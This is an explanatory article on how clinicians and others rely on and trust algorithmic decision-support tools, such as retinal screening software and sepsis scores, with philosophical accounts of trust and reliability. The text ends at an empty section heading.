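# Trust in algorithmic decision support and limited reliance on its outputs

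## What decision-support tools output and what it means to rely on them

An algorithmic decision-support tool gives a person a score, a label or a recommendation for a decision that the person still makes. Judges see risk scores before they rule on bail, and doctors see software readings of scans and photographs before they settle on a diagnosis. Researchers in medicine, psychology, law and philosophy have asked how far the person should follow the tool, often as a question about trust. Many of the best-documented cases come from diagnosis, because a later examination can often show whether the tool was right.

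A primary care practice in Midland, Western Australia, tried one such tool for six months from December 2016. Nurses photographed the retinas of patients with diabetes, and software searched the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The patient's doctor received the result by email, and an ophthalmologist read the same photographs separately. The software marked 17 of 193 patients for referral, and the ophthalmologist disagreed about 15 of them (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*). Six of the 15 had drusen, pale deposits that look much like the fatty leakage of retinopathy. Dirt on the lens and uneven light accounted for others.

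Suppose the software's result for a patient with drusen amounts to "refer", but the ophthalmologist sees nothing that needs a referral. At Midland, the study team sent the doctor the ophthalmologist's reading and counted it as correct. Outside a study, nobody has decided in advance who is right, and specialists miss things too. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% or 73% of the cases that an expert grading standard identified. A doctor who always sided with the ophthalmologist would sometimes send home a patient whom the software had rightly flagged.

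### Kinds of tool and kinds of output

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, sort medical tools by how they relate to the clinician's judgement. Autonomous tools return a diagnostic conclusion that no physician reviews. Assistive tools return something for the clinician to read and use, such as an outline of the layers in a retinal scan or a severity grade. Generative tools write text such as clinical notes, and may leave out or invent details that matter to the patient's care.

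In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic tool in any field of medicine to receive authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It detects diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild. In Abràmoff and colleagues' trial, clinic staff with four hours' training took two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checked whether the four images were good enough. If they were not, the operator retook them up to three times, then dilated the patient's pupils and tried up to three more times. Detectors then searched the images for particular lesions, such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm combined their findings into a single result. The two results read "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" and "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months" (Lee, 2018). The tool has a third output for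 images too poor to grade.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" means no physician interprets the images at the point of care, and that the result is a screen for referral, not a final diagnosis. The FDA still expects physicians to review the result and advise the patient about seeing a specialist, according to its decision summary on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page. Because a person still makes the referral, IDx-DR counts as decision support, but only barely, since a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph has little basis for questioning the result. Assistive tools leave more to the user. Under the US rule for one class of them, in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the software supplies information about a lesion, and the clinical user makes the decisions about diagnosis and care.

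The form of a tool's output is separate from its autonomy. A score is a number, such as an estimated risk. A label puts the patient in a class, and a recommendation names something to do. Many labels are made by applying a threshold to a score, so that patients above it count as ill and those below it as healthy. The makers of IDx-DR fixed their threshold before the trial began. The number of classes is also a design choice. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes a German hospital where the same product sorted patients into four grades, from no retinopathy to severe retinopathy.

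A label doesn't show how close a patient's score was to the threshold, or where the threshold was set. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography software at 12 sites, the new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed resetting. The same mammogram can therefore get a different label after an adjustment that the radiologist never sees.

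Unlike a label, a recommendation depends on a judgment about what is worth doing. IDx-DR gives both in one sentence. A doctor can accept the label but decline the recommendation, for example because the patient is already due to see an eye specialist next week. Whether that doctor "followed the tool" depends on which part of the output is meant.

### How accuracy figures describe a tool

Four measures come up constantly in the literature on these tools. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. In the IDx-DR trial the tool flagged 173 of the 198 participants who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. (The headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model; the one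 for specificity corrects for the way the trial recruited its participants.)

Sensitivity and specificity depend both on the software and on who or what decides whether the condition is present. In this trial, a majority vote of three expert readers decided. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* mentions a Dutch study of IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% and specificity from 85% to 94% depending on the grading standard.

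The base rate is the share of people in the group who have the condition, before anyone consults the tool. It varies widely between places. Of the 819 participants Abràmoff and colleagues could analyse, 198 (about 24%) had the disease. The share was this high partly because, midway through the trial, the team began to seek out people with badly controlled blood sugar so as to have enough cases to measure. Among the 500 participants who entered without that extra selection, the share was still 19%. At Midland it was 1%, or two patients in 193.

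The base rate affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. The Midland tool had a specificity of 92%, slightly higher than IDx-DR's in its trial, yet only 2 of its 17 positive results were correct, compared with 173 of 238 in that trial. Kanagasingam and colleagues attribute this to the low incidence of disease, which they describe as the norm in primary care. When few patients have the disease, even a small share of false alarms among healthy patients can outnumber the correct positive results.

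The remaining measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which applies to scores. It is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Hanhart and Zohar cite pooled values, from tests in working clinics, of 0.959 for retinopathy that calls for referral and 0.974 for retinopathy that threatens sight. They also cite a much lower value for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, its AUROC was 0.63 and it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. The 67% figure is more informative for a doctor on the ward, because an AUROC summarizes performance over every possible threshold and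 a hospital has to pick one.

### Reliance, and outputs that decide or tip a decision

A person relies on a tool when they let its output affect what they believe or do, and so bear the risk that the output is wrong. This broad definition covers a doctor who changes her mind because of an output. It also covers a doctor who reads a photograph as healthy, sees that the software agrees, and skips the second look she would otherwise have taken. Her answer is the same as before, but she now bears the risk that the software has missed a lesion.

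The difference between decisive and pivotal outputs is central to much of the argument about over-dependence on algorithms. An output is decisive if it determines the judgement regardless of what else the user knows. For example, a clinic might have a standing rule that every patient with a positive IDx-DR result gets a referral. The doctor may have looked at the photograph or the patient's history, but under the rule neither can change the referral.

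An output is pivotal if the user weighed other evidence too but would have decided differently without it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines software with a "safety net" used in the German breast-screening programme. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without an alert. If she judges it unsuspicious and the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked, and she must look again and either accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. In those 1,077 examinations the alert was presumably pivotal to the radiologist's reading, since she had just reached the opposite answer without it. The alerts were not decisive, because radiologists rejected more than half of them.

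An output can be pivotal to one radiologist's reading without being pivotal to what happens to the patient. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the German programme, and either can send a case to a consensus conference, which decides on further tests. Of the women whose alerts a radiologist accepted, 541 went on to further tests and 204 turned out to have breast cancer. It would be wrong to credit the alerts with all 204 diagnoses, because some of those women would have reached the conference through the other radiologist.

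An output can also be decisive without being pivotal. In the clinic with the standing rule, the doctor would have referred some patients anyway because their blood sugar had been poorly controlled for years. For them the output was decisive, but it did not change the decision. A single decision in line with a tool does not show which kind of reliance was involved. To tell, one would have to know what the doctor would have done with no output, and what she would have done with the same output and stronger evidence against it.

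### Three ways to limit reliance

Advice against relying too heavily on algorithms can mean quite different things. One is to limit the weight users give an output, meaning how much it affects their judgment. For example, a hospital doctor who knows that a sepsis score has an AUROC of 0.63 might let a high value raise her suspicion a little, but treat the patient's fever and blood pressure as much better evidence.

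Users can also restrict scope, the range of cases and questions for which they consult the tool. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with photographs from one model of camera. It also warned that the tool does not screen for glaucoma. In the trial, six of the eleven participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, received a negative result, which was not evidence about glaucoma either way. The makers built in a further limit on scope by giving the tool a separate output for poor images. Of the 852 participants, 33 received this output, and ten of those had more than mild retinopathy, so a missing result should not be taken as reassurance.

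The third restraint is how much the user does to verify an output before acting on it. Kanagasingam and colleagues propose that an ophthalmologist review every positive result before the practice makes a referral. They propose no such review for negative results, which made up about nine in ten at Midland. The German radiologists also spent different amounts of time on different outputs, with a median reading time of 16 seconds for mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those without a tag and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. Some of that difference must reflect how easy the images were to read, since plainly healthy mammograms take less time with or without a tag. Another 8,032 examinations tagged as normal still went to a consensus conference, and 20 of those women had cancer.

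To check a tool's output, users also need something to check it against. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a clinician who receives a bare referral from IDx-DR has a result and an image but no way to test one against the other. The clinician can still give the result less weight or use the tool for fewer patients.

A user can tighten any one of these limits and leave the others loose, so people who all rely on a tool to a limited extent may use it very differently. A family doctor might limit only the scope of her reliance. She refers every eligible patient whom IDx-DR flags, without opening the photographs, but draws no conclusion from the tool about glaucoma or about patients who already have a retinopathy diagnosis. The hospital doctor with the sepsis score may limit only how much weight she gives it. She glances at the score for every patient on the ward and lets it shift her estimate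 slightly, but never looks into why it is high. An ophthalmologist might carefully re-read each flagged photograph, then accept the software's result entirely whenever she finds nothing clearly wrong.

Official language can confuse different limits on reliance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out US criteria for decision-support software. One is that the software should let professionals review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not "rely primarily" on it. The criterion provides for checking, but its aim sounds like a limit on how much weight professionals give the recommendation. The ophthalmologist who re-reads each photograph has reviewed the basis and may still give the output nearly all the weight.

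Most philosophers who write about trust hold that it involves more than reliance, but they disagree about what else it involves. Someone who limits her reliance on a tool does not necessarily lack trust in it. The family doctor might well say that she trusts IDx-DR for the one thing it does, and the ophthalmologist might say that she trusts the software but still looks at the photographs. Which of these limits, if any, conflicts with trust?

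## What trust adds to reliance, and whether a tool can be trusted

Philosophers usually explain trust as reliance plus something more. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, uses two invented cases to show why reliance alone is not enough. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month, and his plan for next Monday relies on her doing so again. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, makes an appointment with Dr Smith, his doctor of 15 years, and is confident that she can relieve his pain. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

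Philosophers disagree about what Brendan has that Stan lacks. Some point to Dr Smith's motives or commitments. Others would say Brendan relies on her without checking up on her, or lets her answer certain questions on his behalf. The choice between these accounts matters for decision-support tools because software has no motives, but a clinician can stop checking it. It also affects which kinds of limited reliance a person can combine with trust.

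### Goodwill, interests and commitments

Much of the modern debate goes back to Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards you, and not just on their habits or their fear of punishment. She distinguishes trust from other reliance by the possibility of betrayal. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates this with a lecturer who sees a colleague walk past her door at five to twelve every day and starts to treat this as her signal to leave for class. If the colleague fails to appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. But if the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer could reasonably feel betrayed.

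Later philosophers mostly kept the test but explained it differently. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. He argued that we trust people when we rely on them from a "participant stance", treating them as people whose conduct we can resent or be grateful for. Russell Hardin held that I trust you when I believe you take my interests into account because they are mine, which he called encapsulated interest. Katherine Hawley argued that we trust people when we believe they have made a commitment and rely on them to keep it. Her account fits well with the case of a patient who trusts a doctor's professionalism but expects no particular goodwill, which Onora O'Neill raised as a problem for Baier.

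Software seems to have none of what these accounts require. Hardin himself wrote that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one designed to serve his interests, although he might rely on it heavily.

Hatherley applies the same reasoning to medicine. AI has no motives, so it cannot have goodwill towards patients or care about their interests. Trusting a clinician also puts the clinician under an obligation, which software cannot bear. If a tool's wrong diagnosis led to a patient's death, people would blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, because blaming the tool would make no sense. Hatherley compares trust in AI to trust that the sun will rise, which is complete confidence but not trust in any familiar sense.

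Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by breaking trust into components. The person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they don't. All of this can be true of someone who relies on AI. But trust also involves the possibility of betrayal, and in Ryan's view only a full moral agent can betray anyone. The person who trusts also expects the other party to act from a motive such as goodwill or a commitment to the relationship, and AI has no such motives.

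The "rational" account treats trust as a prediction, based on evidence, that someone will do what you need, whatever their motives. AI could be trusted in this sense. Ryan replies that the account describes reliance rather than trust, and borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal trouble. His staff can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they would hardly say that they trust him. People also sometimes trust despite a bad record, for instance when they sign a peace treaty with someone who has broken earlier promises.

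In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI called for the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it. Ryan also has a practical worry about such language, which he thinks gives the software too much credit and makes it easier for developers to deny responsibility for the harm it causes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be unwarranted simply because the conditions for it do not exist, as between people who feel only antagonism towards each other. Hatherley and Ryan claim that these conditions do not exist for software either. If trust requires goodwill or the ability to take on a commitment, they are clearly right about a product like IDx-DR. But they assume that an account of trust between people should settle whether tools can be trusted, which is more doubtful.

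In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) disputes that assumption by pointing out that the standard accounts have counterexamples even among people. A child trusts a parent without assessing the parent's abilities, and colleagues may trust each other's competence with little thought of goodwill. Since no single account covers all trust between people, Ferrario sees no reason to make any one of them the standard for trust in machines. I think this shifts the burden of proof but settles little, because anyone who speaks of trusting a tool still has to say what that adds to relying on it.

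Another reply, *Intentional machines* (2022), accepts that intentions matter for trust and defends trust in medical AI on the grounds that such systems carry intentions in a technically mediated form. On this view, users can ask about a tool's intentions as well as its reliability and competence. For example, a hospital might want to know whether the developers of a readmission-risk score built it to help patients or to cut costs. The question is sensible, but the intentions belong to the developers, who would deserve the blame if those intentions were bad. The reply therefore supports trust in developers at least as much as trust in software.

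Ryan accepts that people can trust developers. In his example, people who use the auction site eBay trust the company to protect them from fraud, but only rely on the algorithms that suggest products. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, also rejects the step from using AI to trusting it, arguing that trust has a specific function that is missing when people interact with AI.

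Hawley's account may be the easiest to extend to tools. Ferrario describes a "contractual" approach derived from it, in which an AI system deserves trust exactly when it does what it is meant to do in the setting where people use it. The authorised use of IDx-DR is a bit like such a contract, since it specifies what the software should detect, in which patients and with which camera. But the company made that commitment, whereas the software can only meet it or fail to meet it.

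On accounts that say tools are not the kind of thing people can trust, limiting reliance on a tool could conflict only with trust in the people behind it. A doctor who double-checks a colleague's every diagnosis may offend the colleague, but she does not wrong a computer program by double-checking its output.

Trust in people normally has a limited scope. Hatherley remarks that you would be wrong to trust a dermatologist friend to take out your wisdom teeth. Trust in developers also seems compatible with giving their product little weight. A doctor might be sure that the developers of a sepsis score mean well and report its error rate honestly, and discount the score because she believes the high rate they report.

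Trust is harder to reconcile with checking. In later work, which Ferrario quotes, Baier wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring", and that someone who audits more shows less trust. On this view, a hospital that audits a developer's figures every month because it suspects they are wrong does not trust the developer very much.

Hatherley is mainly concerned with the patient's trust in the doctor. If a doctor uses AI much as she uses a stethoscope, interpreting its output and fitting it into her own judgement, the patient can go on trusting her. But if AI becomes so accurate that the doctor is obliged to defer to it, the patient depends on something that nobody can trust. A doctor who gives the output limited weight therefore helps preserve her patient's trust. However, if the tool is more accurate than she is, her patients will miss out on some correct diagnoses.

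### Trust as reduced checking

Baier's remark about monitoring suggests a simpler account, in which trusting something means relying on it without checking it much. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) proposed such an account in *Trust does not need to be human*, a reply to Hatherley. They describe a physician who begins by merely relying on a medical AI while she learns how it performs. After enough trials, she has settled beliefs about how well it does and what errors it tends to make. In the next case, she relies on it without updating those beliefs, and she is disposed to spend little time or effort on anything that would update them.

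Ferrario and colleagues call this disposition "simple trust". A person can have it without any evidence that the tool is good. The physician does have evidence, so they say she combines simple trust with "reflective" trust, which involves assessing how reliable something is for the task. They stress that the AI doesn't need any uniquely human properties to be trusted in this way. A doctor who relies on a retinal-screening program and stops monitoring it has simple trust in it.

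Nguyen's account is similar, as *Caveat usor* (2023) observes, but he starts from how people ordinarily talk about objects, as when climbers speak of trusting a rope. To trust something, in his sense, is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone walking across firm ground thinks about other things, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes she checks each step. She relies on the ground in both places but trusts only the firm ground.

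Nguyen accepts Baier's test and argues that objects can pass it. He quotes earthquake survivors who no longer trust the ground, and notes that people talk of betrayal by their own shaky hands or faltering memory. He argues that we use the things we trust almost as parts of ourselves, so when they fail it feels like a failure of our own faculties. Ryan has the opposite intuition, that disappointment is the most anyone could justly feel when a computer won't start or a lift is out of order.

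The difference between their examples may explain part of this disagreement. Someone who finds a lift out of order can take the stairs, but someone in an earthquake is already standing on the ground when it moves. A closer comparison for a diagnostic tool would be a doctor who sends a patient home because of a negative result and later learns that the patient is going blind. She might say that the software had betrayed her. Nguyen's quotations show that people naturally talk this way, but not that the reaction is fair, and he does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism. He also presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in people, so he and Ryan could each be right about a different form.

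Nguyen also does not think that trust in an object is always trust in its designers. A climber with an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after years of use, and she can't learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. He adds that the people who build machine-learning systems often do not understand their inner workings. The rope comparison suits medical software, because a tool that performed well when a hospital bought it may do worse years later, with different cameras and patients.

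On both accounts, more checking generally means less trust. But a doctor can check the tool's general record, or she can check a single output against the patient in front of her. Ferrario and colleagues' physician has stopped gathering evidence about the tool's record. She could in principle still compare each output with the photograph, although she could hardly do that for long without learning something about the tool's errors.

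Nguyen describes trust as a general disposition not to question something. Because this disposition comes in degrees and can survive an interruption, it allows for some checking. A clinic that reviews a small sample of results every year might still trust its software. An ophthalmologist who re-reads every flagged photograph because she worries that the software might be wrong does not trust it on those photographs. People can trust some of a tool's outputs and not others. At Midland, Kanagasingam and colleagues proposed that a specialist review every positive result and no negative ones. A clinic with that rule could trust the software's negative results while still questioning the positive ones.

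By Ferrario and colleagues' definition, however, a person can trust a tool while giving its output little weight. Take the hospital doctor from earlier, who knows that her sepsis score performs poorly and lets it shift her estimate only slightly. Suppose she worked out long ago how much weight to give the score and no longer thinks about the question. She relies on it a little for every patient and hardly monitors it, so she counts as trusting it even though it almost never changes what she does.

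Nguyen's account applies less clearly to the hospital doctor. He writes that trusting an informational source wholeheartedly means accepting its claims without stopping to evaluate the source. The doctor doesn't evaluate the score afresh each time, but she doesn't accept it at face value either. Perhaps she trusts it as a weak clue rather than as an answer. If so, she can give the score little weight and still have an unquestioning attitude, as long as she has decided in advance how much to discount it and doesn't have to ask herself for each patient whether to believe it.

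One objection to reduced-checking accounts is that people stop checking for reasons unrelated to trust. A family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs has no practical way to check IDx-DR on the spot, but she may still worry about it. Nguyen can reply that her worry shows a lack of trust, and Ferrario and colleagues can reply that she lacks the disposition that trust requires, because she would check if she could. Both replies seem right to me, but they make trust harder to observe, because a record of how often doctors open the photograph would not show which of them trust the software.

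### Trust as a property of reliance

In his 2025 paper, Ferrario develops the link between trust and monitoring into a broader theory. He follows the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo in treating trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees, rather than as reliance with something added. On this view, anyone who relies on a tool also trusts it to some degree.

Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a pulmonologist who uses an AI system to tell whether a chest X-ray shows COVID-19. Bob is good at following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. But he also studies its documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions, and had a data engineer build him an interface for inspecting how the system works, because, he says, you can never be too sure. His colleagues get equally good results with far less effort. Ferrario concludes that Bob relies on the system as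 appropriately as his colleagues do, but less efficiently and with less trust.

Trust can increase through less monitoring, but Ferrario also ties it to the gain that a person expects from relying on the tool, net of possible losses, which depends on how confident the person is that the tool will succeed. Suppose Bob's hospital requires him to carry out a fixed series of checks and record his reasons for each treatment decision. He cannot monitor the system any less than this, but his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident that it is accurate. On the 2025 account, a doctor can therefore follow every checking rule and still have high trust in the tool, while the 2020 account seems to leave little room for trust when checks are compulsory.

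However, suppose Bob is equally confident in the system for two patients and checks its output equally carefully for both, but a correct answer would do one of them far more good. Because Ferrario's measure links trust to expected gain, it implies that, other things being equal, Bob trusts the system more for that patient. It seems more natural to say that he has more to gain from the same amount of trust. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative theory systematically.

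Ferrario also assumes that Bob has to choose between the system's prediction and his own. He grants that this may look like an oversimplification, but defends it as a good enough description of many real interactions. Because Bob can only follow the output or ignore it, the example can't show whether giving an output low weight is a form of low trust. If Bob instead raised his estimate of the probability of COVID-19 from 30% to 45% after seeing the output, we would need a further account of how weight and trust are related.

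### Discretionary authority

The philosopher Philip Nickel objects that the concept of simple trust leaves out the people who invite trust. If trust is just a disposition not to check, a physician whose trust in a tool turns out badly seems to have only herself to blame, even if the developers advertised the tool as reliable for exactly the use she made of it. Nickel wants an account that explains why the developers would have wronged her.

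On Nickel's account, a clinician trusts a tool when she is disposed to give it discretionary authority over questions of practical importance, because of what she expects of it. He takes the idea of discretion from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Someone has discretion over a question if no principles laid down beforehand determine the answer, even if the relevant factors can be listed. Nickel gives the example of a clinician deciding whether a frail patient should get a certain intervention. She used to rely on a few pieces of data and her own observations. Her hospital now has a tool that analyses the patient's chart and biomarkers, and she hands over part of her discretion by basing her answer largely on its colour-coded risk score.

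The clinician predicts that the tool will perform well, and she also holds that it ought to, because that is what it is for. This second expectation is normative, but it doesn't require the tool to have a mind. A hospital that installs software to support discharge decisions can expect it to predict readmission decently, much as anyone expects a smoke alarm to detect smoke. Nickel holds that trust requires both authority and expectations. Someone who lets a tool answer a question only because she has no other option does not trust it, and neither does someone who thinks a tool works well but has no use for it.

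A tool can be trusted if it has a suitable function and the clinician has the right expectations of it, but it cannot have obligations. Nickel calls it the object of an obligation and not the bearer. The people who design and deploy the tool have that obligation, and they owe it to the clinician who gave up some of her discretion.

Nickel then sketches how trust in a tool might reduce to trust in these practitioners. One difficulty is that the clinician has usually never met them. Nickel compares her to someone in quarantine who comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels, without knowing whether it is one person or several. Another difficulty is that the clinician relies on the tool's outputs, not its makers' opinions, and good developers can produce a bad tool. Nickel compares the developers to a composer whom a listener knows only through the music. The clinician trusts the developers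 through the tool and directs her everyday expectations at the tool. He leaves open whether the reduction fully succeeds.

Nickel can therefore answer Ryan that a clinician can speak of trusting a tool without supposing that it cares about her, and that people are to blame if it fails. This answer is least convincing when many people share responsibility. If a developer trained a breast-screening tool, hospital staff later changed its threshold, and cancers then went undetected, the radiologist might find it hard to say who had let her down.

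Nickel holds that trust is sound only if its scope is limited. He would have clinicians ask which question they are letting the tool answer, whether there are good reasons to let it, whether they have access to those reasons, and whether the tool's authority stays within proper bounds. Some of these reasons may have nothing to do with accuracy, such as a hospital's wish to save money or to make decisions more consistent among doctors on the same ward. In Nickel's example of unsound trust, managers secretly use a clinical tool to compare their doctors' performance. The doctors believe that the tool only supports patient care and would object to the other use.

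This account is harder to apply when a tool's output is given little weight. If the hospital doctor adjusts her estimate slightly in response to the sepsis score and then makes up her own mind, she relies on the score but gives it little or no authority, because it has not settled any question. Nickel does say that a tool may "help" to answer a question, and his clinician answers hers only "largely" on the basis of the risk score. But he also says he is concerned with cases in which AI replaces the professional's judgement. The idea of authority seems to apply less as a tool comes closer to being one source among many.

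Similarly, a doctor who checks every output against the official guidelines, and acts only when the two agree, has not used the tool to settle any question. She can instead review the tool's overall record from time to time and leave its authority over individual cases intact, just as an employer can review an accountant's work once a year without redoing the sums. The ophthalmologist who re-reads each flagged photograph but accepts the software's result unless she finds something clearly wrong is a borderline case, because the software has authority by default but she can overrule it.

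### Authority over a question and authority over a decision

A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes two ways of trusting a source. Doxastic trust means coming to believe what the source says on some issue, while pragmatic trust means treating what it says as a sufficient reason for a particular decision. A doctor shows doxastic trust in IDx-DR if she lets it settle whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, and pragmatic trust if she also lets it decide whether to refer the patient. The commentary suggests that the two kinds of trust may need to meet different standards.

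A doctor who lets the tool's label settle the diagnosis but declines its recommendation about referral has doxastic trust without pragmatic trust. The same goes for a judge who accepts a risk score as the best available estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. She still has to decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail, which no estimate of the risk can determine.

Authority over a question does not in itself include authority over the decision, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. If a clinic's rule is to refer every patient with a positive result, whoever answers the diagnostic question also decides about the referral. The two can also be hard to separate when the question is broad. Nickel gives the example of a tool that identifies which intervention would do most to prevent a particular patient from returning to hospital. A doctor who gives the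 tool authority over that question has little left to decide, unless she also considers other things, such as side effects or the patient's wishes. Nickel adds that a tool can strongly influence professionals even when they are free to override it, because it affects which judgements they and their institutions regard as reasonable.

A chest X-ray tool shows how a single product can have authority over one answer and not another. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of diagnostic AI. The software sorts X-rays into normal and possibly abnormal. It writes a fully automated report for the normal ones, which no radiologist needs to follow up, and sends the rest to trained physicians. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it passed on nearly all the abnormal images (a sensitivity of 99.8%) and almost two-thirds of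 the normal ones (a specificity of 36.4%).

When this tool clears an X-ray, no radiologist reviews the image. The tool passes the rest to a physician, who makes the diagnosis. Because many of those images are normal, she has little reason to treat the tool's failure to clear one as strong evidence that something is wrong. Even a clear result need not decide the patient's care, since a doctor could accept that the X-ray looks normal and still order further tests for a patient who is coughing blood.

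The same 18 experts, from fields including philosophy, medicine and computer science, tried to find common ground on trust itself, first at a three-day workshop in Lausanne in September 2022 and then by working through five case studies in writing. They treated trust as a relation between two actors that depends on context and develops over time. For each case, they asked what the setting was, who was involved, what framed the relationship, what made the AI trustworthy and what effects trust had. Agreeing on these questions helps in comparing cases but leaves the philosophical dispute largely unresolved. Ferrario was one of the 18, and later that year he published his argument that trust is a property of reliance and not a relation in its own right. Neither Hatherley nor Ryan took part.

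### The proposal to aim for reliance instead

Some writers think trust should no longer be treated as the goal. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues criticise governments and technology companies for trying to fix a perceived lack of public trust in medical AI. They argue that trust can leave people exposed, and that focusing on it distracts from what would make it deserved. They would instead put the effort into reliance backed by strong law and regulation, with ways to deal with problems and imbalances of power as they arise. Deserved trust might then develop from a well-run relationship.

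Hatherley suggests that the European Union's expert group speak of "reliable AI" and reserve the word "trust" for relations between agents. Ferrario still speaks of trust in AI, but he too expects that it may matter less than reliance in people's dealings with AI.

A clinic can describe its policy entirely in terms of reliance with little loss, by stating which patients the tool covers, how much weight its output gets and who checks it. This would avoid the argument over whether software can betray anyone. But the issue that Nickel raises would remain, because a clinic that lets a tool answer a question without review has given it authority over that question, whether or not anyone calls this trust. Regulation also cannot do everything that Kerasidou and colleagues want from it. A regulator can require that a tool perform well across thousands of patients, but the doctor has to judge whether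 its output is right for one of them.

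## What justifies trusting an output for one patient or case

Suppose a hospital has software that calculates chemotherapy doses. Nobody can trace how it gets from a patient's records to a dose, but in tests its doses have nearly always been right. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine a tool of this kind, called dose-AI, and argue that an oncologist is justified in believing that the dose it gives for her patient is right. Their critics would want her to know the reasons for the dose before believing it.

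### A good record as justification

The argument began with computer simulations. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if no person could know them, for instance because there are too many to check in a lifetime. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque. If people had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe the results of very few simulations.

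Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today and you still have the machine tomorrow, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine had made today's by luck. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. For dose-AI, it implies that the oncologist's belief is justified if the tool gives correct doses most of the time, whether or not she understands how it works.

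Goldman's theory doesn't require her to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who vouches for a tool's reliability must be able to give reasons, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification checks that the software correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis looks at whether models built in different ways agree. Their example is a pair of epidemic simulations, one of which represents individual Italians while the other represents movement between populations.
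- A history of successes and failures shows how similar methods have worked before.
- Expert judgement also counts, but they consider it weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

A system that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

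Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, also count debate among scientists as evidence of reliability. Software from BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an existing drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the software then urged caution for those patients. The debate limited the output's scope but did not overturn it.

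Durán and Pozzi acknowledge two problems with the theory. First, a tool with an excellent record may still classify a cancer patient as healthy. The tool remains reliable by the theory's standard, and they leave open whether the patient's doctors may keep relying on it. A single miss is weak evidence against a tool that was expected to miss some cases, but it matters much more if it reveals a kind of patient for whom the tool usually fails. Second, users rarely have all the relevant evidence, so the few facts they do have can influence them too much. For example, a hospital may have seen only the developer's own accuracy figure.

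### The demand for reasons

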